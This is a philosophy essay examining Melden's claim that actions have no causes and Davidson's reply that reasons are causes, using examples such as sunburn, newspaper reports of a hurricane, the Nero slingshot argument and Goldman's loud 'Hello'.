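We can test Melden's step from similar events to a particular one by comparing two burns. Ann falls asleep on a beach and Ben falls asleep under a lamp. Both wake with a burned shoulder. Ultraviolet light damaged their skin in the same way, and a doctor who compared the burns cell by cell would find no difference, but only Ann's is a sunburn. Ultraviolet light on the skin therefore isn't enough to make her burn a sunburn, because Ben's burn had the same sort of cause. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that ultraviolet light did not cause Ann's sunburn, since her sunburn is the burn on her shoulder, and the light caused that burn.

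A defender of Melden could object that the sun makes Ann's burn a sunburn by causing it, whereas a rule makes the driver's movement a signal. But suppose two cooks burn their hands on the same sort of pan, and only one has insurance that covers burns at work. His policy, not the pan, makes his burn an insured one, yet the pan still caused it. The step from "the causes do not make it so" to "it does not have those causes" therefore fails whether a rule or a cause makes the difference.

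The sunburn example also helps the causalist. Ann's and Ben's burns had similar immediate causes but different earlier ones, and the same may be true of the driver's movements. The same muscles contracted on Monday and Tuesday, but the events leading to the contractions may have begun with his noticing the turn on one day and with a stiff shoulder on the other. Davidson holds that when we give a man's reason for acting, we redescribe his action as having had a certain cause, much as we do when we call an injury a burn. To rule this out, Melden would need two movements with matching causal histories, only one of which is an action, and his examples are not of that kind.

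Place even thinks that causes help decide whether two things a person does count as the same action. A man who stained a floor blue as a child by spilling ink later covers a floor with a blue carpet. He made a floor blue both times, but hardly anyone would say he was repeating himself. Place suggests we might say so if we learned that his pleasure in the stain had influenced his choice of carpet.

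### Adding something to a movement

Melden can reply that nobody has managed to say what the further causes are. He reviews theories that add an act of will, a motive or a desire to the arm's rising, and he thinks that they all fail. He asks the causal theorist to name an event that is "common and peculiar to all such cases" as the driver's. Davidson admits that he can't, but says that he doesn't need to. Each bridge collapse has a cause, even though no single sort of event precedes every bridge collapse and nothing else. In the driver's case the event was his noticing that the turn was coming up. Davidson suggests that philosophers miss such events because they look for something a person would observe in himself, like a stab or a qualm, when the event may just be the person's observing something else.

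Melden also argues that the formula is circular. If someone defines raising one's arm as the arm's rising together with a desire, this cannot be the desire to raise one's arm, because the definition would then contain the thing it defines. The desire to warn other drivers is no better, because warning is also an action. Melden considers whether we could start from a desire for an object. The driver is hungry and there is food round the corner, so perhaps his desire to warn the traffic comes down to his desire for food. Melden answers that we cannot understand wanting food without the idea of wanting to do something to get it. A man may want food and do nothing to get it, because someone has tied him up or his doctor has told him to fast. A penniless man may stare at food in a shop window, determined not to steal it, but Melden says he still wants to get it, because otherwise he could not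 be tempted.

If this is right, nobody can explain what an action is by starting with movements and adding desires. Melden takes the dependence to be a logical connection, and so not a causal one. But the circularity alone is an objection only to a definition, and Davidson was not offering one. In 1963 he says that a suitable attitude and belief that cause the action are not enough to define the relation between a reason and the action it explains.

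Melden's comparison with promises is more persuasive. He argues that to understand promising we should look at how people use the words. Because uttering words alone seems unable to bind anyone, people suppose that a promise must consist in something the speaker does in his mind, but Melden replies that no such event has the right features. *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description*, a later essay in the same spirit, argues that there may be no harm in using "willed" or "acted for a reason" to mark the difference between voluntary and involuntary behaviour, but that trouble begins when we take these words to stand for a prior or accompanying mental cause. That is a fair warning against inventing inner events. But promises have causes too, even though they are not words plus an inner event. A mother's nagging may cause a boy to promise that he will write home, and he still makes the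 promise himself.

The strongest support for Melden comes from cases in which a person's reason causes the right movement, but the person still does not act. Davis, who finds an early statement of the standard objection to mental-cause theories in Melden's 1956 paper, considers a man whose arm goes up as a result of his merely coming to have a reason to raise it. Coming to have a reason is not doing anything, so Davis denies that the man raised his arm. Davidson himself gave the best-known example in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the loosening, but he did not let the man go intentionally. By then Davidson had given up his earlier hope of stating sufficient conditions for intentional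 action.

Melden was therefore right that adding a mental cause to a movement isn't enough to make it an action, but it doesn't follow that the cause is irrelevant. Suppose the sun shines through a glass bottle and sets fire to a tent, and the flames burn a man asleep inside. The sun caused his burn, but he isn't sunburned, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on whether the sun causes sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun causes it in the right way, and a movement may likewise be an action only if a reason causes it in the right way. The comparison is imperfect, because we can say that the tent case lacked sunlight on the man's skin, whereas Davidson could not say in general terms what the climber's case lacked.

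### The helpless victim

Melden's remaining argument is about freedom, the subject of his book. He says that if desires were causes they could explain only "further happenings, not actions performed by agents". Anyone in whom such a series of happenings took place "is a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". He seems to reason roughly as follows. A desire comes over the driver, it sets off events in his nerves, his muscles contract, and his arm goes up. Each event causes the next, and we don't find the driver doing anything at any point in the series. Since he plainly does do something, his action cannot be the result of such a series.

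Davidson asks why a cause should turn an action into a mere happening. He suspects that we tend to imagine somebody behind every cause, and so we ask who caused the driver's action. If the driver did, then his causing it was another action, and we can ask who caused that, and so on without end. If he did not, he seems to be at the mercy of whoever or whatever did. Davidson replies that some causes have no agents. A structural defect can make a bridge collapse without anyone bringing it down. The driver's noticing the turn and his wanting to arrive safely are causes of this kind. They are changes and states in him that he need not have produced by an earlier act. Because they are his reasons as well as causes, they make his movement a free and intentional action rather than something that happens to him.

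Some philosophers say that the driver does cause his own action. Davis reports that Roderick Chisholm held that a man who is responsible for raising his arm must have caused both his act and the arm's motion. Davis finds this counter-intuitive, since "He caused himself to raise his arm" does not describe the normal case. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions*, hold that agents cause the results of their actions, not the actions themselves. Neither view would have appealed to Melden, who complains in *Free Action* that philosophers who credit agents with a special causal power make a mystery of the most commonplace matter.

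Melden's argument relies heavily on the word "helpless", and Davidson's reply is effective against it. A swimmer is helpless in a strong current because it carries him the same way whatever he wants. The driver's arm goes up because he wants to signal, and it would have stayed on the wheel if he had wanted to drive straight on. If his wants had no influence on his arm, he would be more like the swimmer. Davidson's reply does not settle whether the driver is free if events before his birth fixed what he would want. But that problem concerns how far back the causes go, and Melden's argument was supposed to hold for any cause, including a decision the driver made a moment earlier.

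### The contradiction

Davidson's charge that Melden contradicts himself would hold even if Melden had better arguments. Melden cannot consistently identify the driver's raising of his arm with the arm's going up, accept that the arm's going up has causes, and deny that those causes also caused the raising. That is like saying that ultraviolet light caused the burn on Ann's shoulder, that this burn was her sunburn, and that ultraviolet light did not cause her sunburn.

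Davidson seems to be right about what Melden believed. In *Free Action*, Melden writes of correctly applying the word "action" to "an observed motion of someone's arm", and he thinks that in very special circumstances we can describe a bodily happening as an action. He also insists that actions are "no mere happenings". But an action may still be a happening of a special sort, just as someone who is no mere clerk may still be a clerk.

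Melden's arguments against causes are more naturally read as arguments against identifying the action with the movement. He says that a desire, if it were an inner event, could at best explain the movement that occurs when a person raises his arm, leaving a gap between the movement and the action. But if the action is the movement, there is no gap, and a desire that causes the movement also causes the action.

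### Two repairs

A defender of Melden could give up the claim that the driver's raising of the arm is identical to the arm's going up, and say instead that in suitable circumstances the movement constitutes the action. Many philosophers hold that a lump of bronze constitutes a statue without being the same thing as the statue, since the lump existed before the sculptor cast it and would survive if someone beat the statue flat. The foundryman who made the lump did not make the statue, and the defender could likewise say that the muscles caused the movement but not the action. This fits Melden's remarks about money, since coloured paper constitutes a payment only within a system of conventions.

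The contradiction disappears, but the defender must now say that two events occurred in the driver's arm at noon, though a bystander saw only one. A third event will also be hard to avoid. If the raising is distinct from the rising because it depends on circumstances, the signalling should be distinct from the raising because it depends on the rules of the road. Melden would then have to take back his remark that, in the proper circumstances, raising one's arm is signalling.

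Constitution does not give him the conclusion he wanted either. Once the law recognises the banknote and the customer owes the money, whatever puts the note in the grocer's hand also gets the grocer paid. In the same way, if the circumstances that make the movement a raising are already in place, whatever makes the arm go up seems to bring about the raising too. The foundryman escapes responsibility for the statue only because the bronze became a statue later, whereas the driver's arm does not go up first and then become an arm he is raising. The defender therefore still needs a reason for denying that the muscles caused the action.

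On Davis's account, an act could lack a cause even though the bodily motion has one. He treats the motion of the arm as the last part of the act, which begins with a volition, or act of will, and continues through the nerves and muscles. The earlier parts cause the motion, but if nothing caused the first part, the whole act had no cause. This is consistent, and Davis does not claim that volitions are in fact uncaused. But Melden could hardly adopt this account, because he argues that the idea of acts of volition leads to contradiction, and he expects physiologists to go on tracing bodily happenings to their causes without stopping at an uncaused event.

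The other repair keeps the identity and takes Melden to be writing about explanation. On this reading, when he denies that the muscles caused the action, he means that citing the driver's muscles cannot explain why he signalled. Much of *Free Action* fits this. Melden says that a motive explains conduct in an altogether different sense from the one in which a spark explains the explosion of petrol vapour and air, and that when we ask for a motive we are not asking what produced a movement. The view is consistent, because we can explain an event under one description without explaining it under another. The pan explains why the cook has a burn, and his insurance policy explains why the burn is an insured one, though he has only one burn.

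Melden would then have to give up the claim that actions have no causes, since the driver's signal would have all the causes that his arm's going up had. Davidson could also accept most of what remained. He agrees that a reason explains an action only under certain descriptions, and that giving the reason places the action in a pattern of rules, practices and expectations. He also agrees that such explanations do not depend on laws the way explanations in the natural sciences do. He adds that the reason is a cause, and a distinction between kinds of explanation does not show that he is wrong.

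Melden would also lose the helpless-victim argument. He feared that if a person's conduct had causes, the person would be a victim of them. If the driver's raising of his arm has causes, and only the way we explain it is special, then by Melden's reasoning the driver is still a victim, however we explain what he did. Melden could avoid this by accepting Davidson's reply that a cause need not make anyone a victim, but then he would have no reason to deny that actions have causes.

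## Whether an event's causes depend on how it is described

To reject claim 3, that whatever causes an event causes anything identical with it, Melden's defender has to say that an event's causes depend on how it is described. Davidson thinks this confuses "caused" with "explains". "Caused" relates two events, while "explains" relates statements, so how we describe an event matters only when we explain it.

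### A hurricane in two newspapers

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson imagines a hurricane that causes a catastrophe. Tuesday's *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. We can then reason as follows:

1. The hurricane caused the catastrophe.
2. The hurricane is the event on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*.
3. The catastrophe is the event on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*.
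4. Therefore, the event on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused the event on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*.

The conclusion sounds odd, but it must be true if the first three statements are. Otherwise, whether the hurricane caused the catastrophe would depend on which page the story was printed on.

The same replacement ruins an explanation. "There was a catastrophe because there was a hurricane" helps explain why people lost their homes. "The event on page 13 happened because the event on page 5 happened" does not, and it might even lead a reader to suspect that the newspapers were to blame.

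A better description can also improve an explanation. Davidson imagines a catastrophe in a village, which we begin to explain by redescribing it as an avalanche. There are rough statistical laws about avalanches, which tend to occur when heavy snow falls after a thaw and a freeze, because the new snow does not bind to the old. To explain why this avalanche came when it did and covered the area it did, we would need an even more precise description. The avalanche had the same causes however we described it, but we could not use them to explain it until we had described it suitably.

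In "Causal Relations" (1967), Davidson uses this point against the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Suppose a man slips on a ladder, falls and dies. Mill held that the slip was only part of the cause, since people often slip without dying, and that a full statement of the cause would include other conditions, such as the man's weight. Davidson replies that if the man weighed twelve stone (about 76 kilograms), his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man whether or not anybody mentions his weight. Only the description of the cause was incomplete. Mentioning his weight helps explain why the fall killed him, but it doesn't change the fall.

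The same holds for the driver. "His raising of his arm to signal a turn" is a fuller description than "his arm's going up". But if both describe the same event, the fuller description does not add to the event any part that the muscles did not cause.

### Laws that need not use our words

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whose account of causation most of these writers had in mind, held that one thing causes another when it comes before it and things like the one always come before things like the other. His definition seems to make causation depend on description after all, because any two events are similar in some respects and different in others. Whether the hurricane caused the catastrophe would then depend on which similarities our words picked out.

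Davidson replies that Hume's definition has two readings. On the stronger one, "A caused B" entails a particular law about events of the kinds that we mention. There would have to be a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes, or even one connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. On the weaker reading, "A caused B" entails only that there is some law that covers the two events under some true descriptions, which may not be ours. Davidson accepts the weaker reading, which he puts roughly like this:

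A caused B if and only if some descriptions of A and B, when substituted for "A" and "B" in "A caused B", produce a sentence that follows from a true causal law.

We can therefore know that one event caused another without knowing the law that covers them. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that it did, although nobody has a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. According to Davidson, the generalization "Fragile things tend to break when struck hard enough" is evidence that such a law exists. Refining the generalization would not produce the law, which would be quantitative and use quite different concepts.

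His 1967 paper shows how a statement about particular events could follow from a law. Suppose every short circuit of a certain kind causes exactly one fire of a certain kind a minute later, and every such fire results from exactly one such short circuit a minute earlier. If there was exactly one such short circuit at 3.00, we can deduce that it caused the only such fire at 3.01. Now suppose an insurance clerk calls the short circuit "the event that cost the electrician his job" and the fire "the largest claim of the year". No law connects lost jobs with large claims, but the clerk can truly say that the first event caused the second.

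Davidson uses this account to answer the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that motives are not ordinary causes, since saying that a man acted because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do the same if the circumstances were repeated. Davidson replies that saying a rock broke a window does not imply any particular law either. On his account, if the threat caused the man's action, some law must cover the two events, but it may be a law about nerves or chemistry rather than threats. This leaves open whether the man's reason explains anything.

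A weakness of this account is that it relies on "some descriptions" without saying which ones count. Davidson points out a similar difficulty with defining causes as sufficient conditions. Suppose we describe a sneeze in another town as "the sneeze that took place in a world where there was exactly one short circuit of that kind at 3.00". If anything fits this description, there was such a short circuit, so there was also a fire. Under this description, the sneeze is sufficient for the fire. To exclude such cases we would have to restrict the allowable descriptions, and Davidson doubts that any simple restriction would work, so he does not offer his account as a definition of causation.

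The gap is real, but it does not help Melden. A suitable restriction would specify which descriptions can appear in laws without making the effects of the hurricane, or the causes of the driver's action, depend on the description a speaker chooses.

### The logical connection argument

The logical connection argument depends on the opposite assumption, that a link between two descriptions can prevent one event from causing another. Melden says that a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect". Applied to a driver who wants to signal and does so, the argument is:

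1. A cause and its effect must be logically distinct.
2. Wanting to signal and signalling are not logically distinct, because we cannot say what it is to want to signal without mentioning signalling.
3. Therefore, wanting to signal does not cause signalling.

Philosophers have defended the second premise in different ways. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, distinguishes three versions of the argument that Davidson replies to.

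One version of the argument starts from the fact that we redescribe an action when we give its reason. "He was signalling" gives the driver's reason for raising his arm, but it is only another description of what he did. On this argument, the reason cannot be a cause, because causation needs two events and there seems to be only one. But redescribing an event by its cause does not make them one event. Speaks gives the example of a patient's pain, which we can redescribe as the event that the dentist's drilling caused without implying that the pain was the drilling.

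In another version of the argument, the reason entails the action or the action entails the reason. Davidson questions whether there is any such entailment. He flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, but "flipping the switch" has no logical relation to "wanting to turn on the light". "Turning on the light" does seem to have one, but he calls this link grammatical, since he can want to turn on the light and not do it.

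The remaining version is that causal statements are empirical, or knowable only through experience, while the connection between a reason and an action is a matter of meaning. Davidson's best-known reply is that redescribing two events can make a causal statement analytic, or true by virtue of its meaning, without changing whether one event caused the other. If a hurricane caused a catastrophe, we can call the hurricane "the cause of the catastrophe" and say "The cause of the catastrophe caused the catastrophe". We need no evidence to know that this sentence is true, yet it is about the same two events as "The hurricane caused the catastrophe", which someone had to find out. The first premise is therefore true if it means that a cause and its effect must be different events, but false if it means that our descriptions of them must be logically independent.

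Davidson then supposes that the link is as close as his opponents could wish, so that wanting to turn on the light just is being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on. The want and the belief would then entail the action, just as "It is water-soluble and someone put it in water" entails "It dissolved". We would still learn something from hearing about the want, because "Putting it in water caused it to dissolve" does not entail that the thing is soluble. But the explanation would be thin, and it would be more interesting to learn that the substance had a certain crystalline structure, if experiments had connected that structure with dissolving.

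He thinks that wants explain more than solubility does. We define solubility by a single test, but a person's wants also show in his feelings and in other things he does. The driver who wants to arrive safely may check his mirrors and feel uneasy in fog. He also usually knows, without observing himself, that he wants to arrive safely.

In a later essay on Hume's theory of pride, Davidson gives another example of a conceptual link between cause and effect. It is a necessary truth that someone who is proud of having a beautiful house believes that he has one, and Davidson agrees with Hume that this belief is also one cause of the pride. He leaves open whether Hume's own analysis of causation allows for such cases.

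The logical connection argument therefore fails to show that reasons are not causes, but it contains a valid point about explanation. "The cause of the catastrophe caused the catastrophe" is true but explains nothing, so a true causal statement need not be an explanation. Reason explanations also differ from explanations in chemistry. It took experiments to discover that things with a certain crystalline structure dissolve in water, but we can see without an experiment why a man who wants to warn the traffic would do something he thinks will warn it. Davidson accepts that the contents of the driver's attitude and belief must be logically related to the description under which we explain his action. Melden could still hold that the two kinds of explanation differ, but this gives him no reason to deny that the want was also a cause.

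Murray (1995), in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?*, reports that Davidson drew "a small industry of criticism" by combining causal relations with explanations that do not depend on laws, and that much of this criticism was about what sort of causal connection remains between the reason and the action.

### Nero and the fire

So far, "caused" has linked two phrases that refer to events. But many causal statements don't refer to events, at least on the surface. "There was a fire because there was a short circuit" uses "because" to join two whole sentences. If that were the basic form of causal statements, their truth might depend on their wording after all.

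Davidson has an argument against this. He takes a sentence such as "The fact that a short circuit occurred brought it about that there was a fire" and applies two principles that seem safe. The first lets us replace a name or description with another that refers to the same thing. If the fire was in Jones's house, and that house is the oldest building on Elm Street, then the short circuit also brought it about that there was a fire in the oldest building on Elm Street. The second lets us replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one. Together, these principles lead to an absurd result.

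Davidson uses classes in his proof, but Anscombe (1969), in *Causality and Extensionality*, mentions that it would work equally well with numbers. The only even prime number is 2. Consider the number of numbers n such that n is an even prime and there was a fire. If there was a fire, only 2 meets both conditions, so the answer is 1. If there was no fire, nothing meets both, so the answer is 0. We can now take the following steps:

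1. "There was a fire" is logically equivalent to "The number of numbers n such that n is an even prime and there was a fire is 1". We may therefore replace the first sentence with the second.
2. Suppose that the emperor Nero fiddled. The number of numbers n such that n is an even prime and Nero fiddled is then also 1. Since the two descriptions refer to the same number, we may replace one with the other.
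3. "The number of numbers n such that n is an even prime and Nero fiddled is 1" is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled". We may therefore replace it with "Nero fiddled".

We end up with "The fact that a short circuit occurred brought it about that Nero fiddled". Any other true sentence could replace "Nero fiddled", so the short circuit would have caused every fact.

Davidson keeps both principles and denies that causal statements fundamentally join sentences. In "The short circuit caused the fire", the verb joins two phrases that refer to events, much as "stabbed" joins two names in "Brutus stabbed Caesar". He treats "Jack fell down, and this brought it about that he broke his crown" similarly, taking it to mean that there was a fall by Jack and a breaking of his crown, and that the first caused the second. The argument about Nero does not apply, because no sentence follows "caused".

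Anscombe accepts the reasoning about Nero but draws a different conclusion. She gives up the principle that we can always replace one description of a thing with another. Suppose that General de Gaulle had the biggest nose in France, and that his speech led to an international crisis. We might say there was a crisis because the President of the French Republic made a speech. But we would object to saying there was a crisis because the man with the biggest nose in France made a speech, since it was not because of his nose. Similarly, a child may have died because his mother is Rhesus-negative, and she may be the tallest girl in town, but he did not die because she is the tallest girl in town.

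Anscombe explains the difference by the description's position in the sentence. "Concerning the man with the biggest nose in France, there was a crisis because he made a speech" is true, and the description is used only to identify the man. "There was a crisis because the man with the biggest nose in France made a speech" is false unless his nose had something to do with the crisis. She concludes that it is harmless to call causal statements intensional, that is, not extensional.

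Anscombe's examples are convincing, but they all contain "because" followed by a whole sentence. Davidson can accept them, since he agrees that we cannot freely replace descriptions in a sentence with "explains", and "because" is often used to explain. "The speech by the man with the biggest nose in France caused the crisis" identifies the speech in a silly way, but it is hard to hear as false. Anscombe ends her paper unsure of what depends on whether we can properly present an effect in a proposition. In the driver's case, Davidson needs only one sense of "caused" that relates events and lets us replace one description of an event with another. Even if "caused" also had a sense in which the choice of description matters, Melden's contradiction would remain.

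### The loud "hello"

Goldman has a case that is harder for Davidson to answer, because it does not seem to depend on the word "because". As *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) reports it, John answers the phone with a loud "Hello" because he is tense. He would have said "Hello" anyway, since he was answering the phone. His tension therefore seems to be a cause of his saying "Hello" loudly but not of his saying "Hello". If these were one event, his tension would both be and not be one of its causes. A defender of Melden might similarly say that the muscles are a cause of the arm's going up but not of the driver's raising it.

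Goldman concludes that John performed two acts. Monroe Beardsley, in *Actions and Events*, holds that something's reddening and its reddening slowly are one event, and he accepts that this requires him to give up the view that causal contexts are thoroughly extensional. Needham, in *Causation*, proposes that we treat causation as a connective between sentences rather than a relation between events. He says this is enough to block the inferences that Davidson's critics find counterintuitive. Anyone who treats causation this way must answer the argument about Nero, and Anscombe's restriction on replacing descriptions is one way to do so.

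Davidson's "Causal Relations" discusses sentences like Goldman's, though not John's "Hello" itself. For example, someone might say that a collapse was caused not by the fact that a bolt gave way but by the fact that it gave way so suddenly. The bolt gave way only once, and suddenly. Davidson suggests that "caused" in such a sentence means "causally explains". The fact that the bolt gave way suddenly may explain the collapse when the fact that it gave way does not. Similarly, John's tension explains why he said "Hello" loudly but not why he said "Hello" at all, and both can be true of a single utterance.

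Davidson can defend this reading of "caused" with linguistic evidence that Zeno Vendler collected, so it isn't just a convenient way out of trouble. The evidence suggests that phrases we form from verbs sometimes stand for events and sometimes for facts. "His saying 'Hello' loudly" keeps the adverb of "He said 'Hello' loudly", so it is easy to hear it as "the fact that he said 'Hello' loudly". "The greeting that John shouted down the phone" could only stand for the event, and John's tension does seem to have helped cause that event, since it made him push out more air.

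Another of Davidson's examples supports him. Flora dries herself with a coarse towel, and splotches appear on her skin. If her drying herself with a coarse towel caused the splotches, we can conclude that her drying herself caused them, even if a soft towel would have done no harm. The statement stays true when we shorten the description of the cause. It would be strange if we could not also shorten the description of an effect, and say that John's tension helped to cause his greeting.

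Someone might still object that John's greeting did not depend on his tension, because he would have greeted the caller without it. The American philosopher David Lewis gives a way to develop this objection in *Events*, which he first read as a paper in 1981. He holds that one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. On this view, John's "Hello" depended on his tension only if a soft "Hello" would have been a different event.

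*Events* illustrates how hard such questions can be with the case of a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4.12, when he would otherwise have died at 4.08. If the death could not have happened at any other time, it would not have occurred without the doctor, so the doctor caused it, which is the wrong result. But if any death of this patient would have been the same event, something could have caused it only if he would otherwise have lived forever. Lewis responds by distinguishing the features an event must have from those it merely happens to have. A follower of Lewis could therefore say that two events occurred when John answered the phone, one that would still have occurred if he had spoken softly and one that could not have been soft, and that his tension caused only the second.

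The best defence of Goldman's verdict may be that "his saying 'Hello'" and "his saying 'Hello' loudly" refer to different events. But causation would then still be extensional, meaning that an event's causes do not depend on how it is described. Melden cannot use this defence without giving up the claim that the action is identical with the bodily movement.

### Killing Jim and firing the gun

Goldman argues that if John's killing of Jim was his pulling of the trigger, then the killing caused the gun to go off, which sounds wrong. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, defends the view that there was one action. He thinks that people who say what caused something usually mean to explain it as well, so a listener takes "John's killing of Jim caused the gun to go off" to mean that what John did made the gun go off because it was a killing. That is false. Besides, we call the action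 a killing because of Jim's death, and the death can't explain the shot that caused it. But the statement is true if we take it only as saying which event caused which.

Pfeifer argues that people can state a cause without explaining anything. He imagines a man who has never seen or heard of a gun. The man pulls the trigger, and there is a crash, a puff of smoke and a large hole in whatever he was pointing at. He can tell his neighbours that pulling this thing made it do that. They understand him, and what he says is true, although none of them knows of any regularity that would explain it.

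Pfeifer also discusses Goldman's example of John playing the piano, which puts Smith to sleep and wakes Brown. Goldman thinks it clear that John's putting Smith to sleep did not wake Brown. Pfeifer does not find this clear, because John put Smith to sleep with piano music and Brown was within earshot. The statement that putting Smith to sleep woke Brown is no longer puzzling once we know how John did it. Since this information is about the same action, the example suggests that the oddness of such statements comes from the choice of words.

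*Act individuation and basic acts* is more cautious. It allows that "John's killing of Smith caused the gun to go off" may not be false, but doubts that we can explain away all of Goldman's examples by saying that causal statements are not extensional, since they probably usually are. This is consistent with Davidson's view that "caused" is extensional when it relates events, with an exception only where a speaker is explaining one fact by another.

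"The driver's muscles caused him to raise his arm" sounds odd in the same way. We expect a statement about what caused a person to do something to tell us what led him to do it, such as a threat or a sudden thought, and a muscle contraction isn't that kind of thing. But if his raising his arm was the same event as the arm's going up, the contraction caused it, even though saying so wouldn't help someone who asked why he was signalling.

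### Emphasis and contrast

Changing which words we stress can change whether a causal statement is true. *Referring to events* (Dretske 1977) argues that stress, pitch and intonation can influence the meaning of what we say because of the peculiar way we refer to events. Suppose that a driver's indicator is broken, so he signals with his arm. It is true that he *signalled* with his arm because he was about to turn, and that he signalled *with his arm* because his indicator was broken. Swapping the stresses makes both statements false, since the coming turn was his reason for signalling and the broken indicator was his reason for using his arm.

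The stress shows which alternative the speaker has in mind. The driver signalled, rather than turning without warning, because he was about to turn. He used his arm, rather than the indicator, because the indicator was broken. Similarly, John said "Hello" rather than nothing because he was answering the phone, and he said it loudly rather than softly because he was tense. On this view the phone call and the tension are not rival causes of John's "Hello", because the call explains why he said it and the tension explains why he said it loudly.

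It is less clear whether the alternatives belong only to explanation or also to causation. Davidson can say that they belong only to explanation. The driver's signalling had many causes, including his noticing the turn and the failure of his indicator, and the contrast shows which one a speaker is looking for. But people also stress words in sentences with "caused", as in "John's saying 'Hello' *loudly* caused the baby to wake". Davidson must hold that "caused" means "causally explains" in all such sentences. In recent decades, Jonathan Schaffer has defended the other view, that causation itself involves contrasts, so that one thing rather than another causes one thing rather than another. On this view, "The tension caused the greeting" is incomplete, just as "Ann is taller" is incomplete until we know whom she is taller than.

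Contrastive causation would not help Melden either. Suppose a contraction of the driver's muscles, rather than their staying relaxed, caused his arm to go up rather than stay down. If his arm's going up was his raising it, the contraction also caused his raising it, as long as we keep the same alternatives. With different alternatives, the claim may be false. For example, the contraction may not have caused him to raise his arm *rather than have it jerk up in a spasm*, because his muscles would have contracted in a spasm too. But changing the alternatives changes the question, not just the description of the event.

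### Whether an action has causes under a description

As Anscombe warned, the phrase "his action under the description 'signalling'" does not name a special object, so we need another way to understand the question of whether an action has causes under a description.

If the question is what caused an event, it does not matter how the event is described. A driver may signal to traffic and wake a child by raising his arm. If the raising, the signalling and the waking are one event, whatever caused the raising also caused the signalling and the waking. So if his wanting to warn the traffic caused the signalling, it also caused the waking, although he had no wish to wake anyone. Likewise, if the contraction of his muscles caused his arm to go up, it caused his action under every description.

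Whether a cause explains an event depends on how the event is described. His wanting to warn the traffic explains why he signalled, but not why he woke the child. The muscle contraction explains why his arm went up, but it doesn't by itself explain why he signalled. If Melden meant only this, his denial is true, but the contraction is still one of the causes of the signalling.

The answer also depends on what we are comparing the action with. If we ask why the driver's arm went up on Monday rather than staying on the wheel, we can cite the contraction of his muscles. But his muscles contracted in the same way on Tuesday, when he was stretching, so the contraction does not explain why he signalled on Monday rather than stretching. To explain that, we would have to cite something earlier, such as his noticing that his turn was coming up.

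## Whether raising an arm is the same event as the arm's going up

The argument that the driver's muscles caused his action assumes that his raising his arm was the same event as his arm's going up. Many philosophers deny this and so reject claim 1, which Melden and Davidson both accepted. If they are right, the four claims no longer conflict, and there may be a better defence of Melden's conclusion than his own.

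### "I moved my arm" and "My arm moved"

The verb "move" can be transitive, as in "I moved my arm", or intransitive, as in "My arm moved". Hornsby began *Actions* (1980) with this difference. Helen Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, explains that "move" belongs to a class of verbs in which the transitive sentence entails the intransitive one. If Susan boiled some water, the water boiled, and if John shook the table, the table shook. "Raise" and "rise" work the same way, although they are two different words.

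Phrases formed from such verbs are often ambiguous. "The shaking of the table" can stand for what John did or for what the table underwent, and "bodily movement" can stand for the driver's moving of his arm or for the motion of the arm. This may be why claims 1 and 2 both seem plausible. It is hard to deny that "some actions are identical with bodily movements" if this means that some actions are movings of the body, or that "those bodily movements have causes" if this means that the body's motions have causes, such as muscle contractions. But if "bodily movement" means something different in each claim, we can accept both without concluding that muscle contractions cause actions.

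The ambiguity does not excuse Melden. He wrote of applying the word "action" to an observed motion of an arm, so he meant motions in both claims. The ambiguity also does not prove that the moving and the motion are two things. One event might have both a transitive and an intransitive description, just as one event was both a signalling and a waking of the child.

### Davidson: nothing added

In "Problems in the Explanation of Action" (1987), Davidson asks what must be added to my arm's going up to make it my raising my arm, and answers "nothing". An arm can go up without anyone raising it, so something more must be true when someone does raise it. But Davidson says this adds to our description of the event, not to the event itself. Some risings of arms are raisings in the same way that some trees are oaks, and nothing has to be added to a tree to make it an oak.

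An opponent may say that the driver *made* his arm go up, and that what made it go up cannot be its going up. Davidson replies that we need not suppose there was an event of making. If I drop an egg and it breaks, there is a dropping and a breaking, but no third event of the one causing the other. If there were, we would need two more events to connect the causing with the dropping and the breaking. He also repeats the regress argument he had used against Melden, in which each act of making would need another before it.

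The last argument works only against the view that an act of making the arm go up comes before the raising. It is not an objection to the view that raising the arm *is* making it go up, and that the driver does nothing before raising it.

Davidson's view also has the awkward consequence that raising an arm is sometimes the arm's going up and sometimes an earlier event that causes it. Suppose someone's left arm is paralysed and he raises it with his right, using a rope and pulley. According to Davidson, his raising the left arm is then his pulling the rope, and the arm's going up is an effect of that action, not part of it. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez objects that the ordinary and paralysed cases should be alike, since in both someone causes an arm to rise. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, makes the point with a man who raises his hand, his glass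 and the nail on his little finger in a single gesture. The raising of the glass is plainly not the motion of the glass, and Hyman thinks that being parts of the man does not make the hand and the nail any different.

Davidson has a reason for treating the two cases differently. When a man raises his left arm with a rope, he does something else first, and that can be his action. When he raises it directly, he does nothing else, so the arm's motion seems to be the only candidate for his action. This reasoning assumes that the action must be one of the events in the series that runs from the nerves through the muscles and the arm to the traffic behind. Someone who accepts the assumption could still identify the action with an earlier event, as Hornsby did in 1980.

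### Hornsby: the action is a trying

Hornsby argues that "He raised his arm" can answer the question "What did he do?" but "His arm went up" cannot, and concludes that his action was not the motion. A distinction she draws in a later paper, *Anomalousness in Action* (Hornsby 1999), weakens this argument. There she separates an action, which is a particular event, from a thing done, which many people can do many times. The answer to "What did he do?" names a thing done. Although "raise his arm" names a thing done and "his arm went up" does not, one event could still have made both "He raised his arm" and "His arm went up" true.

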